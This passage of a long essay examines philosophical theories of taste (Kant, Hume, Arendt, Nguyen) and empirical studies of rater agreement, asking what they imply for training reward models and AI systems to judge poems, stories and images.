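Developers who prefer Mothersill's view to Costelloe's can train on the works themselves. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts each word of admired texts from the words before it. Training reduces the average penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next word. If the model gives "liked" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "To live without him", the penalty is 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a word with a probability of 1 in 2. Surprising words therefore have a large effect on training, and nobody has to explain why they are good.

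It is less clear what the model learns from such poems. "Liked it not" works partly because nobody expects such a mild phrase there, so a model that has learned to expect the phrase should now avoid it. Ideally the model would learn to understate grief in new ways, and training on many such poems may teach it to. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicts existing words. Sibley says that a failed and a successful picture in the manner of Degas may be more alike in their neutral features than either is like a successful Fragonard. A new poem can likewise resemble Wotton's in vocabulary, length and metre without being good.

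Developers can also build a reward model from pairs in which an admired work always beats a model's attempt at the same subject. The reward model may learn an easier difference, such as old spelling, and then reward any poem containing "thou". Developers can reduce this risk by modernizing the spelling and including recent works, but there has been less time to see whether admiration for recent works lasts. They also have to choose the range of works. Training on a single author, as some researchers have done, gives a consistent style but makes one writer's habits the standard for everybody.

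### Who sets the standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a proposal of this kind for AI in general. It argues that developers shouldn't treat human preferences as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and they change with time and context. AI systems should instead follow normative standards appropriate to their roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a more specialized system would follow criteria suited to its task.

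Their objection that current training confuses people's judgments about whether something meets a particular norm with their overall preferences applies directly to taste, since it can be unclear whether raters are saying which sonnet is better or which they like more. They would have developers decide which norm matters and ask raters about that.

But the standards of a role can differ from those of a craft. If Ana asks for a rhyming verse for her aunt's birthday card, a good assistant writes one that her aunt will like, even if a good poet would wince at it. A tutor helping her write better poems should tell her that such rhymes are forced. Both systems may know the same things about poetry, but they respond differently because they have different purposes.

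The proposal specifies who sets the standards, whereas most rubrics leave that to whoever wrote the prompt. For a poetry tutor, the negotiators might include students, teachers, poets and publishers, which would be fairer than letting one company decide. But they could all endorse elegance and condemn affectation without agreeing about particular poems. They would have to negotiate over examples as well as principles, and say which of two actual elegies the tutor should prefer and why.

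The people who negotiate a craft's standards could still agree on a bad one. If editors, teachers and readers had negotiated the norms of English poetry before free verse appeared, they might well have required metre. They would have described their craft accurately, but a system trained on those norms would have marked down every poem that didn't scan. Developers could let the parties reopen the agreement, but someone would first have to recognize that a poem that broke the rules was good.

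## The view that taste claims agreement but cannot be proved

Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that nobody can prove a judgment of taste. The first readers to see that a free-verse poem was good, for example, could not have proved it by the rules of metrical poetry. But Kant also thinks that someone who calls a poem beautiful is demanding that everyone else agree, so he has to explain what could justify that demand without proof.

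### Why "beautiful for me" sounds wrong

Kant contrasts the beautiful with the agreeable, which is whatever pleases a person's senses, such as Canary wine. A drinker is happy to say the wine is pleasant "to me", but Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a poem "beautiful for me". Someone who calls it beautiful is judging for everyone, and thinks people who disagree lack taste.

For Kant, this demand concerns what people ought to enjoy, not what they will enjoy. He describes a host who entertains so well that all the guests enjoy themselves. We say such a host has taste, but the host relies on generalizations about what guests tend to like. A reward model trained on pooled votes has much the same skill.

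Kant's justification starts from the idea that pleasure in beauty is *disinterested*, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the object. Asked whether a palace is beautiful, a visitor might complain that its builders wasted the sweat of the people, or say that on a desert island a comfortable hut would do just as well. Kant allows both replies but says neither answers the question, which is whether the visitor takes pleasure in simply looking at the palace. If Ana loves a poem because her sister wrote it, her pleasure gives Ben no reason to share it. If the poem still pleases her when she ignores that, she can't trace her pleasure to anything peculiar to her, and Kant thinks she must suppose that Ben has the same grounds for pleasure.

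But the rhythm might please her only because it resembles a song from her childhood, without her realizing it. Kant therefore needs a positive reason to think that her pleasure comes from something everybody has.

### Free play

He finds it in two mental abilities that people also use to gain knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, imagination organizes what we perceive, and understanding supplies the concepts that guide it. Someone looking at a tile, for example, sees it as green and square. When we look at something beautiful, the two abilities fit together, but no particular concept determines how. A reader of Wotton's epitaph might hear "liked it not" first as a joke, then as grief, then as good manners, and feel that the lines hold together without choosing among them. Kant calls this *free play* and thinks we experience it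 as pleasure.

His argument then has three steps:

1. People can share knowledge. If one person sees correctly that a tile is green and square, everyone else ought to agree.
2. This is possible only if imagination and understanding can work together in the same way in everyone.
3. Pleasure in beauty comes from those two abilities working together.

Kant concludes that someone who feels this pleasure may expect it of everyone. A particular verdict can still be wrong, because people mistake charm or emotion for beauty, as Ana did in the week her dog died. Kant thinks people who make this mistake misapply the right to demand agreement, but that the right still exists.

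Paul Guyer and other critics ask whether free play occurs every time we perceive something. If it does, everything we see should strike us as beautiful, even an empty car park. If it doesn't, free play must require something more than knowledge does, and people might differ in whether they have it. Even if Ana and Ben can both see that a tile is green, the same poem might not produce free play in both of them.

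Henry Allison replies that Kant is trying to show only that demands for agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular one is. Kant's remark about misapplying a right fits this reading. But Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell think the argument has to support particular verdicts, and I think they are right. If Ana wants to know whether she may tell Ben that he is missing something, it hardly helps her to learn that somebody could be entitled to say that about some poem.

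Theodore Gracyk reads Kant as accepting that every object can legitimately be called beautiful. That would answer the objection, but it would leave developers no reason to prefer one story to another. Rind, in *Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste*, thinks another version of the argument avoids the objection "in a strict sense", because it relies on a premise Kant uses nowhere else. Kant can't justify the demand for agreement by surveying readers, because he insists that it doesn't rest on "a collection of votes".

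### The antinomy of taste

Kant restates the problem as an antinomy, a pair of claims that both seem unavoidable and yet contradict each other:

- Judgments of taste don't rest on concepts. If they did, people could settle their disagreements by proof.
- Judgments of taste do rest on concepts. If they didn't, nobody could claim that others ought to agree, and it would make no sense to quarrel about taste.

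Kant's solution is that "concept" means something different in each claim. No one can deduce that a sonnet is beautiful from a definite concept, such as *having fourteen lines*. But the demand for agreement may rest on an indefinite concept, which can't be used to prove anything. Kant says this is a concept of the "supersensible", which underlies both people and the objects they perceive, but which nobody can know.

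In *Kant's Theory of Taste* (2001), Allison separates the clarification of "concept" from the appeal to the supersensible, and describes the appeal as problematic and much criticized. A reader can accept the clarification alone, which shows that the two claims are consistent, and Kant says this is enough. But two claims can be consistent without both being true, so the right to demand agreement still depends on the argument from free play.

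### The young poet

Even if that argument fails, Kant may be right about how people should reach their verdicts. He describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, although his friends and the public dislike it. Their dislike doesn't change his mind, though he may change the poem to win recognition. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, he may decide for himself that he was wrong.

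Kant recommends this stubbornness only in matters of taste. If one man sees a distant wood where everybody else sees a town, he should doubt his eyes, and enough witnesses can prove him wrong. If a hundred people praise a poem he doesn't find beautiful, he may wonder whether he has read enough poems of that kind, but neither their praise nor critics' rules can prove to him that it is beautiful. Kant says he would sooner suppose that the rules were wrong, just as he would judge a dish by tasting it and not by hearing the ingredients. The hat poem, which met every criterion on its rubric, shows why it is sensible to doubt such rules.

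Kant still thinks critics are useful, because they can correct and broaden people's taste by analyzing examples. He also thinks taste, more than any other ability, needs examples of work that people have admired for a long time. A young poet who reads Homer should learn how to look for principles of his own, not copy Homer's verdicts or style.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt emphasized another of Kant's ideas, that people should test their judgments by thinking from the standpoint of everyone else. Celine Nguyen writes in *Why We Like Things* that Arendt compared judgments of taste to political opinions. Neither can compel agreement the way a proven fact can. The person judging can only "woo the consent of everyone else" and hope they agree.

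To woo Ben, Ana needs only some hope that he will come to see what she sees. She doesn't need to show that his mind works like hers, so Arendt's version can survive the failure of Kant's argument. But if Ben listens patiently and the poem still doesn't move him, Arendt's account makes it hard to say why he is wrong, and the two may have reached a faultless disagreement.

Kant wants people to set aside their own circumstances, whereas Arendt, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Enlarged Thought in Arendt and Kant* (2016), has particular people's standpoints in mind. Someone choosing a poem for a funeral might imagine hearing it as the widow, and then as a grandchild who has never been to a funeral.

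### Why not look up the answer?

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), explains the young poet's independence differently. Nguyen thinks verdicts of taste can be straightforwardly correct or incorrect. That makes it puzzling that people take pills on a doctor's word but won't adopt a jazz expert's opinion of a recording. Nguyen answers that people aim at correct verdicts for the sake of working them out.

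Many games have this structure. A rock climber tries to reach the top without pulling on the rope, though she may not care about being at the top. Someone reading a mystery tries to identify the murderer without turning to the last page. Readers of a poem still have to try to get it right, because otherwise they could stop at the first interpretation they liked and would have no reason to check it against the lines.

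Nguyen imagines a museum visitor called Brandon, who looks only at what the audio tour tells him to. He accepts its verdict on a painting only after he has seen the relevant details for himself, but he never looks for others. Nguyen thinks Brandon's verdicts may be perfectly good even though his aesthetic life is poor. Another character, Kate, thinks hard about every film she sees, but sometimes judges films she hasn't seen because she knows the director's other work. Some of her claims are unfounded, but her aesthetic life is going well.

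This account offers some comfort to Oliver, who worried that learning to love Mozart would spoil the music he already enjoyed. Nguyen used to be happy with fast food and TV dinners, but learned to appreciate better cooking on a trip with a friend. He then returned to a small town where little of the food was good. Nguyen enjoyed fewer meals afterwards but thinks the change was an improvement, because judging food carefully is worthwhile even when the food turns out to be bad. Oliver could reply that he cares more about enjoyment than about careful judgment.

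A critic might also accept that appreciation is what matters but deny that it works like a game. People may look closely at a painting because that is how they come to appreciate it, without making correctness a goal for the sake of pursuing it.

### Taking someone's word for it

Suppose a friend with excellent judgment tells Ana that a film is beautiful. She hasn't seen it. May she call it beautiful too?

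Riggle's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing* sets out two principles that suggest she may not. The acquaintance principle requires people to form beliefs about aesthetic value from first-hand experience, and the autonomy principle requires them to use their own capacities. Brandon satisfies the first but largely fails the second, while Kate's verdicts on films she hasn't seen satisfy the second but fail the first.

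Pessimists about aesthetic testimony conclude that Ana can't properly believe the film is beautiful on her friend's word. Jon Robson suggests that the rule limits only what she may assert, so it would be odd for her to announce that the film is beautiful, but she can believe it. His view seems closer to ordinary practice, since people buy tickets on a friend's word. Aaron Meskin replies for the pessimists that Ana learns from a recommendation only how likely she is to judge the film beautiful herself.

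Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, argues that such testimony is usable, and that people avoid it because they have adopted a social norm against it. The norm would explain why a friend's disagreement can make Ana doubt her verdict but shouldn't make her replace it. If she doubts her verdict, she goes back to the film, but if she deferred to her friend, she would lose interest in it. The form of the testimony also matters. If two friends disagree about the animated film *Paprika*, learning that 83% of critics liked it gives them nothing more to look at, while a good critic's essay may send them back to particular scenes. People who want something other than appreciation can relax the norm. For example, an art historian tracing the spread of a style should sometimes defer to other experts.

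### Can a system judge, or only predict?

A system that calls a poem beautiful may be passing on the testimony of the people whose responses it learned from. Kant would probably say that is all it can do, because he thinks only beings that are both animal and rational can find things beautiful. A pure spirit, with reason but no body, could recognize what is good but not what is beautiful, and a language model that feels nothing would be in a similar position. Kant also says that "All tulips are beautiful" isn't a judgment of taste, because it generalizes from judgments about single tulips. A reward model likewise scores a new poem by generalizing from earlier ones, although, unlike Kate with her unseen films, it does process the poem.

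On the other side, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Celine Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgments of taste, from literary criticism to ratings of their answers. But containing judgments doesn't give something the ability to judge, since a library of reviews contains thousands of them too. Nguyen's own training as a designer is a better argument that models can judge. She looked at a great many images, learned to classify them and got feedback from peers and mentors, which is roughly how developers train a model. She thinks people differ from models in the detours they take, such as the hours she spent on Belgian fashion of the 1990s, and in the tastes they pick up from people they love. Those are differences in how taste develops, though, and they don't show that a model can't judge.

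C. Thi Nguyen's account leaves more room for machine judgment than Kant's. If a verdict can be correct, a system might reach it by searching for details, proposing an interpretation and revising it. But Nguyen also counts emotional responses as part of the process, so it is unclear whether a system without feelings would be doing the same thing. Its verdicts alone wouldn't show whether it was, since an excellent predictor of good judges' verdicts would give the same ones.

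Developers can test whether a model responds to a poem or to other people's opinions of it. They could ask for a verdict, then tell the model that 90 out of 100 readers disagreed. In a separate trial, they could point out a line it had overlooked. Kant's young poet might reread the poem in both cases, but would change his verdict only if he found a reason in it. A model that reverses its verdict when told the number is predicting or deferring, though a model that keeps its verdict may still feel nothing.

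### Helping people judge

If Nguyen is right that the value lies in working out a verdict, even a system with perfect judgment shouldn't just tell Ana the answer. The goal of training would be a system that helps her judge.

Suppose Ben finds a poem cold. The system could point out that the speaker changes in the last stanza, or show him an elegy that expresses grief more openly. It could explain why one reader might find the poem's restraint moving and another might find it evasive. It could also describe how the poem might sound to a widow at a funeral, but it would leave the verdict to Ben. The system could do all this without feeling anything, by learning which remarks have helped earlier readers see something they had missed.

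The system would still have to choose which features to mention, and a list of merits can steer Ben as effectively as a verdict. He could end up like Brandon even if the guidance is balanced. The system might therefore ask Ben what he noticed before offering any guidance, and offer less as he improves.

This target doesn't suit every task. An editor with 500 submissions may want a ranking, and someone choosing a film needs a recommendation, which Nguyen is happy for experts to give. A system that writes poems also has to choose among its own drafts. It could show Ana two drafts and explain how they differ, but it would need some other standard to decide which two to show.

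To judge whether the help worked, developers need to know what Ben can do afterwards without the system, which is difficult to measure. His rating of the help is a poor guide, because he may prefer hearing that he was right to being sent back to the poem. His agreement with expert critics is also a poor guide, because a system could raise it just by telling him their verdict.

Developers could randomly assign readers to spend a month with the system, with a version that delivers verdicts, or reading alone. Everyone would then take the test for delicacy, looking for the substituted sentence in a new story. Developers could also have the system occasionally point out a rhyme that isn't there, to see whether readers check. Both tests measure attention to the text. To find out whether readers also judge better, developers would have to ask for their reasons and have someone decide whether those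 reasons support the verdict, a decision that also requires taste.

Votes are much easier to collect. A reader can compare two short poems in a minute, and each choice helps train the reward model. Suppose people who read alone find the substitute half the time, and those who have used the system for a month find it 60% of the time. If each reader takes the test once, developers need nearly 400 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would then know that the system had helped, but not which of its remarks to reward. They could reward remarks that send readers back to the poem, but confusing remarks would do that too.

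## How far people agree

The rival views of taste require different amounts of agreement between people. If taste is each person's own, Ana and Ben can disagree about every poem they read. Pooled votes help predict what Ana will like only if her taste resembles other people's. Hume's standard also requires people to respond alike, at least when they are in a good state to judge. Psychologists have measured agreement, mostly about pictures and faces, by having people rate the same things and working out why their ratings differ.

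### Splitting up a rating

Suppose Ana and Ben rate two poems from 1 to 7:

| | Elegy | Witty poem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The elegy's average is 1 point above the overall average of 4.5, and that point is due to the object. Ana's average is half a point above the overall average, and that half point is due to the rater. Adding both to 4.5 gives an expected rating of 6 from Ana for the elegy. She gave it a 7, and the extra point comes from the pairing of Ana with that poem.

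The extra point might reflect Ana's taste, or just the fact that her dog died that week. A single rating can't separate the two, so each person has to rate everything twice. If Ana rates the elegy again a week later and still gives it a point more than expected, taste is the better explanation. If the extra point has gone, it was probably an accident.

With many people and many objects, researchers estimate how much of the variance in ratings comes from each part. Shared taste is the variance due to the objects, which is large when some please nearly everyone more than others do. Private taste is the variance due to pairings that repeat. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp combined them in the *beholder index*:

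beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

An index of 0 would mean that people's lasting preferences were identical, and an index of 1 that they had nothing in common. The formula leaves out differences between raters' average scores, because Ana's higher average may mean only that she uses the scale more generously. Hönekopp also proposed a second version that counts these differences as private taste.

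### Paintings, faces and landscapes

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and did so again a week later. Those whom the researchers told to follow their own taste produced these results:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
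|---|---|---|
| Object (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Pairing (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Unrepeatable error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Differences between the two sessions account for the rest. Private taste made up about three quarters of lasting taste for the paintings, but only about a third for the faces. The second version of the index gives 0.79 for the paintings and 0.44 for the faces.

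The other women had to ignore their own taste and rate how much people in general would like each picture. The index fell to 0.27 for faces and 0.68 for paintings. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. The women seem to have shared an idea of which faces most people find handsome, but to have agreed much less about which abstract paintings most people like. So developers can't assume that raters will agree once they set their own preferences aside, although asking what others like is different from asking which is better.

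The index also depends on which objects people rate. If the shared variance for the paintings had been three times as large and private taste had stayed the same, the index would have been 0.49 instead of 0.74. Adding some paintings that almost everyone hates could have that effect. Leder and colleagues tested the pictures beforehand and chose a mixture of liked and disliked ones to avoid an artificially high index. Likewise, readers who all rank Milton above Ogilby may well disagree about which of two competent stories by language models is better.

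Art history students did not consistently agree more than psychology students across 14 scales for rating abstract art, so knowing little about art may not explain why psychology students disagree about paintings. *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020) compared 50 students from each field. Both groups rated three abstract works, by Wassily Kandinsky, Joan Miró and Fritz Winter, and lines and colours taken from them, then repeated the task at least two days later. For liking the whole works, the index was 0.81 among the art history students and 0.91 among the psychology students. For finding them interesting, it was 0.95 and 0.98.

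Three works are too few for precise estimates. When Specker and colleagues repeated the study with 50 new people without art training, the index for whether the works looked happy or sad fell from 0.41 to 0.21, though the index for liking barely changed. Art history students may also fall far short of Hume's true judges. Comparisons of trained and general readers of AI prose come closer to testing his view.

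People agreed more about what the works were like than about whether they liked them. In the original study, the index for both groups together, where lower values mean more agreement, was 0.34 for warm or cold, 0.43 for heavy or light, and 0.86 for liking.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared how much people agree about faces, landscapes, artworks, and the interiors and exteriors of buildings. Participants rated how pleasing each image was, and in another task pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). In both tasks they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and much less about architecture and art.

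*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) used Vessel and colleagues' data to calculate how well each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. The mean correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. Two individuals agree less than this, because a group's average is a better guide to shared taste than any one person's ratings. In a large group, a correlation of 0.31 with the average corresponds to about 0.1 between two people.

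In a second experiment, the same people rated landscapes and the exteriors of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes, but were equally consistent in repeating their own ratings of both, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while responses to art and architecture depend more on each person's experience.

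People don't always agree more about natural things than about cultural ones. Bruder and colleagues had 62 people rate 22 singers, who performed the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria. Listeners agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop. The researchers had expected the most agreement on lullabies and the least on opera, which they considered the least natural style. Listeners' preferences were highly individual in every style, although the human voice is as natural as the human face.

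People agree a good deal about faces and landscapes, and much less about things people make. Developers want models to make stories, poems and designs, so they should expect their data to reflect plenty of private taste. But these studies used pictures and voices, and the proportions of shared and private taste may be different for writing.

### Why a reliable average isn't agreement

The women in Vienna agreed little about the paintings, with an average correlation of about 0.2 between two women's ratings. Yet the paintings' average ratings had a reliability of 0.92, as measured by Cronbach's alpha. These figures are compatible because the reliability of an average indicates how closely it would match the average from another group of the same size. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that alpha rises as researchers add raters,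 even if the raters agree no more than before.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If the average correlation between two raters is r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose the correlation between two people's ratings, r, is only 0.1, so one person's ratings are little help in predicting another's. The average of 10 raters' ratings still has a reliability of 0.53, rising to 0.92 with 100 raters and 0.98 with 400. Averaging cancels most of the private taste and chance variation in each person's ratings and leaves the taste they share, however small. High reliability therefore doesn't show that individuals agree strongly, just as a big enough poll can reliably show that a party has 51% support without showing a consensus.

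Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, found that average beauty ratings were consistent between groups of people, but individuals agreed much less. They had 757 people in the United States each rate the beauty of 225 photographs from a set of 900 showing animals, objects, people and scenes. When they divided the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.976. The average correlation between individuals was only 0.40. A photograph's average rating explained 36% of the variation in the ratings people gave.

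Brielmann and Pelli then had 59 more people rate 45 photographs twice. They attribute 19% of the variation to shared taste and 58% to private taste, but these figures aren't comparable with the beholder index because they come from squared correlations. Squaring the correlation between two people's ratings shows how well one person's ratings predict the other's, which understates shared taste because each person's ratings are only a rough guide to the taste they share. Without the squaring, the two figures are roughly equal.

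Rankings of AI models can hide disagreement in the same way. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on half the pairs, and the crowd workers as a group often disagreed with the experts. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because a model's position depends on thousands of judgments. A developer can therefore trust the ranking but still know little about which of two particular answers a reader would prefer.

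### A ceiling on prediction

Disagreement limits how accurate a shared reward model can be. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B. A model that gives each story a single score has to predict the same choice for everyone. If it predicts A, it is right about 60% of readers, and if it predicts B, it is right about 40%. Guessing doesn't help. A model that predicts A with probability q is right with probability

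0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

If 60% of readers prefer text A to text B, a model that sees only the two texts can predict a reader's choice at most 60% of the time, by always predicting A. More data or computing power can't raise that limit. Over many pairs, the maximum accuracy is the average size of the majority. If half the pairs split readers 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10, it is 75%.

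If readers choose A over B 60% of the time, a model that knows who is reading may be able to predict their choices with more than 60% accuracy. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) discusses the case in which everyone has a fixed preference. A model with perfect knowledge of each reader could then be right every time. But if each reader has a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day, even a personalized model can't expect to be right more than 60% of the time. Developers can tell these cases apart by asking the same readers again.

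In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. The panels were unanimous on 17% of comparisons, split four to one on 36%, and split three to two on 47%. The average majority was 74.1%, so no single scorer could have matched more than that share of these designers' choices.

The ceiling for predicting designers outside the panel is lower, because each panel member's own choice helps to create the majority. Even if five people chose by tossing coins, the majority would include 69% of them on average. The splits in *TASTE* imply that two designers on the same panel agreed about 58% of the time, which puts the ceiling for a new designer at 70% or less. All nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested were far below that, agreeing with the panels' majorities at most 55% of the time.

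*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 15 people compared each pair of clips from commercial text-to-speech systems. Where there was a clear majority, 76% of listeners sided with it on average. But when the researchers randomly split each group of 15 in two, the two halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from most of those majorities about what new listeners would prefer. Some benchmarks have a higher ceiling only because they leave out the pairs that divide people.

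Personalization has so far produced modest gains. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of AI-generated images. The best general reward model was right 64.3% of the time when predicting which of two images a person it had not seen before would rate higher. Their personalized model, given a small sample of each person's ratings, was right 66.3% of the time.

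People aren't necessarily better than AI at predicting someone else's taste. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), 30 participants compared predictions of their own ratings without knowing which came from AI systems and which from other people. All the AI systems scored higher than the human predictors. A system can learn some of a person's private taste, though this may be hard to do from a few examples.

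### Do published labels predict new people's choices?

Developers often treat the average rating of an image as the correct answer about how good it looks. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested whether these averages predict the choices of people who didn't provide the ratings. They connect the practice of averaging with Kant because it treats the average as an impartial verdict and attributes each person's departures from it to personal interests. But Kant didn't think votes could settle what is beautiful. Feminist philosophers have argued that supposedly neutral standards tend to reflect the tastes of people who already have cultural authority.

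Goree and colleagues showed 165 people pairs of photographs from AADB, a widely used collection with published aesthetic scores. Each person saw 20 pairs shown to everyone and 80 shown to nobody else. They chose the photograph they enjoyed more, or said that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. The researchers treated the last three answers as no preference and tested whether the published scores predicted a preference for one photograph, the other, or neither.

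The scores were right 42.7% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three possible outcomes would be right about a third of the time, so the scores contained some information, but not much. The test was also generous, because the researchers chose the cut-off for "no preference" that gave the scores their best result. Part of the problem may be the wording. The original raters judged the photographs' aesthetic quality, while the new participants said which photographs they enjoyed more, and some of them always chose the ones of dogs.

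Accuracy ranged from 28.75% for one participant to 57.5% for another. Goree and colleagues conclude that the labels represent some people's tastes much better than others', but the range is weak evidence for this. Eighty pairs give only a rough estimate for any one person. Even if the labels were 42.7% accurate for everyone, chance alone would spread 165 people's results from about 28% to 57%. The study gives stronger evidence that the labels predict newcomers' choices poorly.

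The researchers also tried an existing method of personalization, using the 20 common pairs to adjust a model to each participant. Average accuracy barely changed, but its standard deviation across participants roughly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.129. That is much more than chance would produce, so the adjustment probably made the model more accurate for some people and less accurate for others. Participants' demographics and the photographs' style and content together explained only 2.3% of the variation in whether the labels matched people's choices, so the researchers couldn't easily predict whose choices would differ from the labels. Choices matched the labels more often for some pictures of animals and less often for pictures with rifles or military uniforms.

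### What agreement would prove

Even universal agreement wouldn't establish a standard of taste. Nearly everyone likes sugar, probably because of how human bodies work, but someone who dislikes it isn't making a mistake. Leder and colleagues suggest that evolution may help explain why people agree about faces. If so, this agreement could likewise show what humans tend to enjoy without showing that anyone who enjoys something else is wrong.

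Upbringing and fashion can also make people agree. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* found that Chinese and Western viewers responded differently to the two traditions' paintings, though both groups preferred landscapes to pictures of people. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* found that, for abstract images, differences in how closely people's tastes match the average seemed to come entirely from their environments, not their genes. Agreement within one country or generation may therefore show only that people learned to like the same things.

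Homer's lasting appeal is harder to explain as fashion. Shared biology could still explain it, but that wouldn't count against Hume's view, because he bases the standard of taste on human nature. On the fittingness theory, by contrast, even if everyone enjoyed a poem, we would still have to ask whether it deserves to be enjoyed.

Disagreement doesn't settle whether there is a standard of taste either, because a standard can exist that most people miss. Hume thinks true judges are rare, so he can accept that a random group of readers will disagree about many stories. But he also expects better judges to disagree less. If careful, experienced judges disagree as much as everyone else, he can't explain their disagreement by saying that most people are poor judges.

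## Whether trained judges perceive more or only like different things

Hume expects good judges to disagree less than other people because they notice more. Suppose every editor in an office rejects a story that Ana loves. They may have noticed something she missed. But they may also have spent years learning, mostly from one another, which stories editors are supposed to dislike.

### What training might do

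On the perception hypothesis, training sharpens people's attention, so trained judges should give the same work the same verdict twice, agree with one another, and respond to real features that other people miss. On the preference hypothesis, training gives people the tastes of a group they have joined, so their verdicts should follow status and fashion, and change when they learn that a work has a famous maker or a high price.

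The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the best-known case for the preference hypothesis in *Distinction* (1979). He drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. University teachers and artists were much more likely than manual workers to pick Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* as a favourite piece of music, and much less likely to pick *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people absorb such preferences at home and at school, mistake them for natural good taste, and use them to recognize who belongs to their own class. He thought even Kant's disinterested pleasure was the attitude of people comfortable enough to ignore what things are for.

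The surveys show that taste correlates with class, but the perception hypothesis predicts that too. University teachers had more schooling and more chances to hear Bach, so they had more of what Hume calls practice. The surveys can't show whether a manual worker with the same practice would hear more in the music or only learn to name the right composer.

In *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares taste to a priesthood. Priests who have mastered complicated purity rules agree about new cases, and may feel real disgust when someone breaks a rule, even if the rules have no basis. Alexander finds it suspicious that sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and laughed at it by 1950, because human perception doesn't change that fast. He allows that the facts behind expert taste may be obvious only to people who have trained their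 attention, but he leans towards the priesthood analogy.

Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence for either hypothesis, since priests agree with one another as much as people who can all see the same thing do. A more informative test is to hide who made a work and check whether experts' verdicts still match some fact they haven't been told.

### Trained and general readers on the same texts

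For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate programs in creative writing (MFAs). The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Alice Munro and Han Kang. For each excerpt, they were given 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. Three AI models got the same instructions. The researchers then paired 150 human excerpts with AI excerpts in the style of the same author.

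Readers saw each pair without knowing who had written what, and said which excerpt was better written. The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees in the United States and Britain. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and each had to explain their choice in two or three sentences.

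In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writing tasks were based on. Three trained readers and 21 general readers then judged each of 90 new pairs.

| | Odds ratio | Chose the AI excerpt | Kappa | Two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, trained readers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
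| Prompted AI, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned AI, trained readers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned AI, general readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If AI excerpts win a share p of the choices, then

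odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) / ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1 means an even split. The ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI excerpt over the human one, so it makes preferences look stronger than they were. At an odds ratio of 0.13, trained readers picked the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one, not about eight times as often, as the ratio might suggest.

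Kappa measures how far readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

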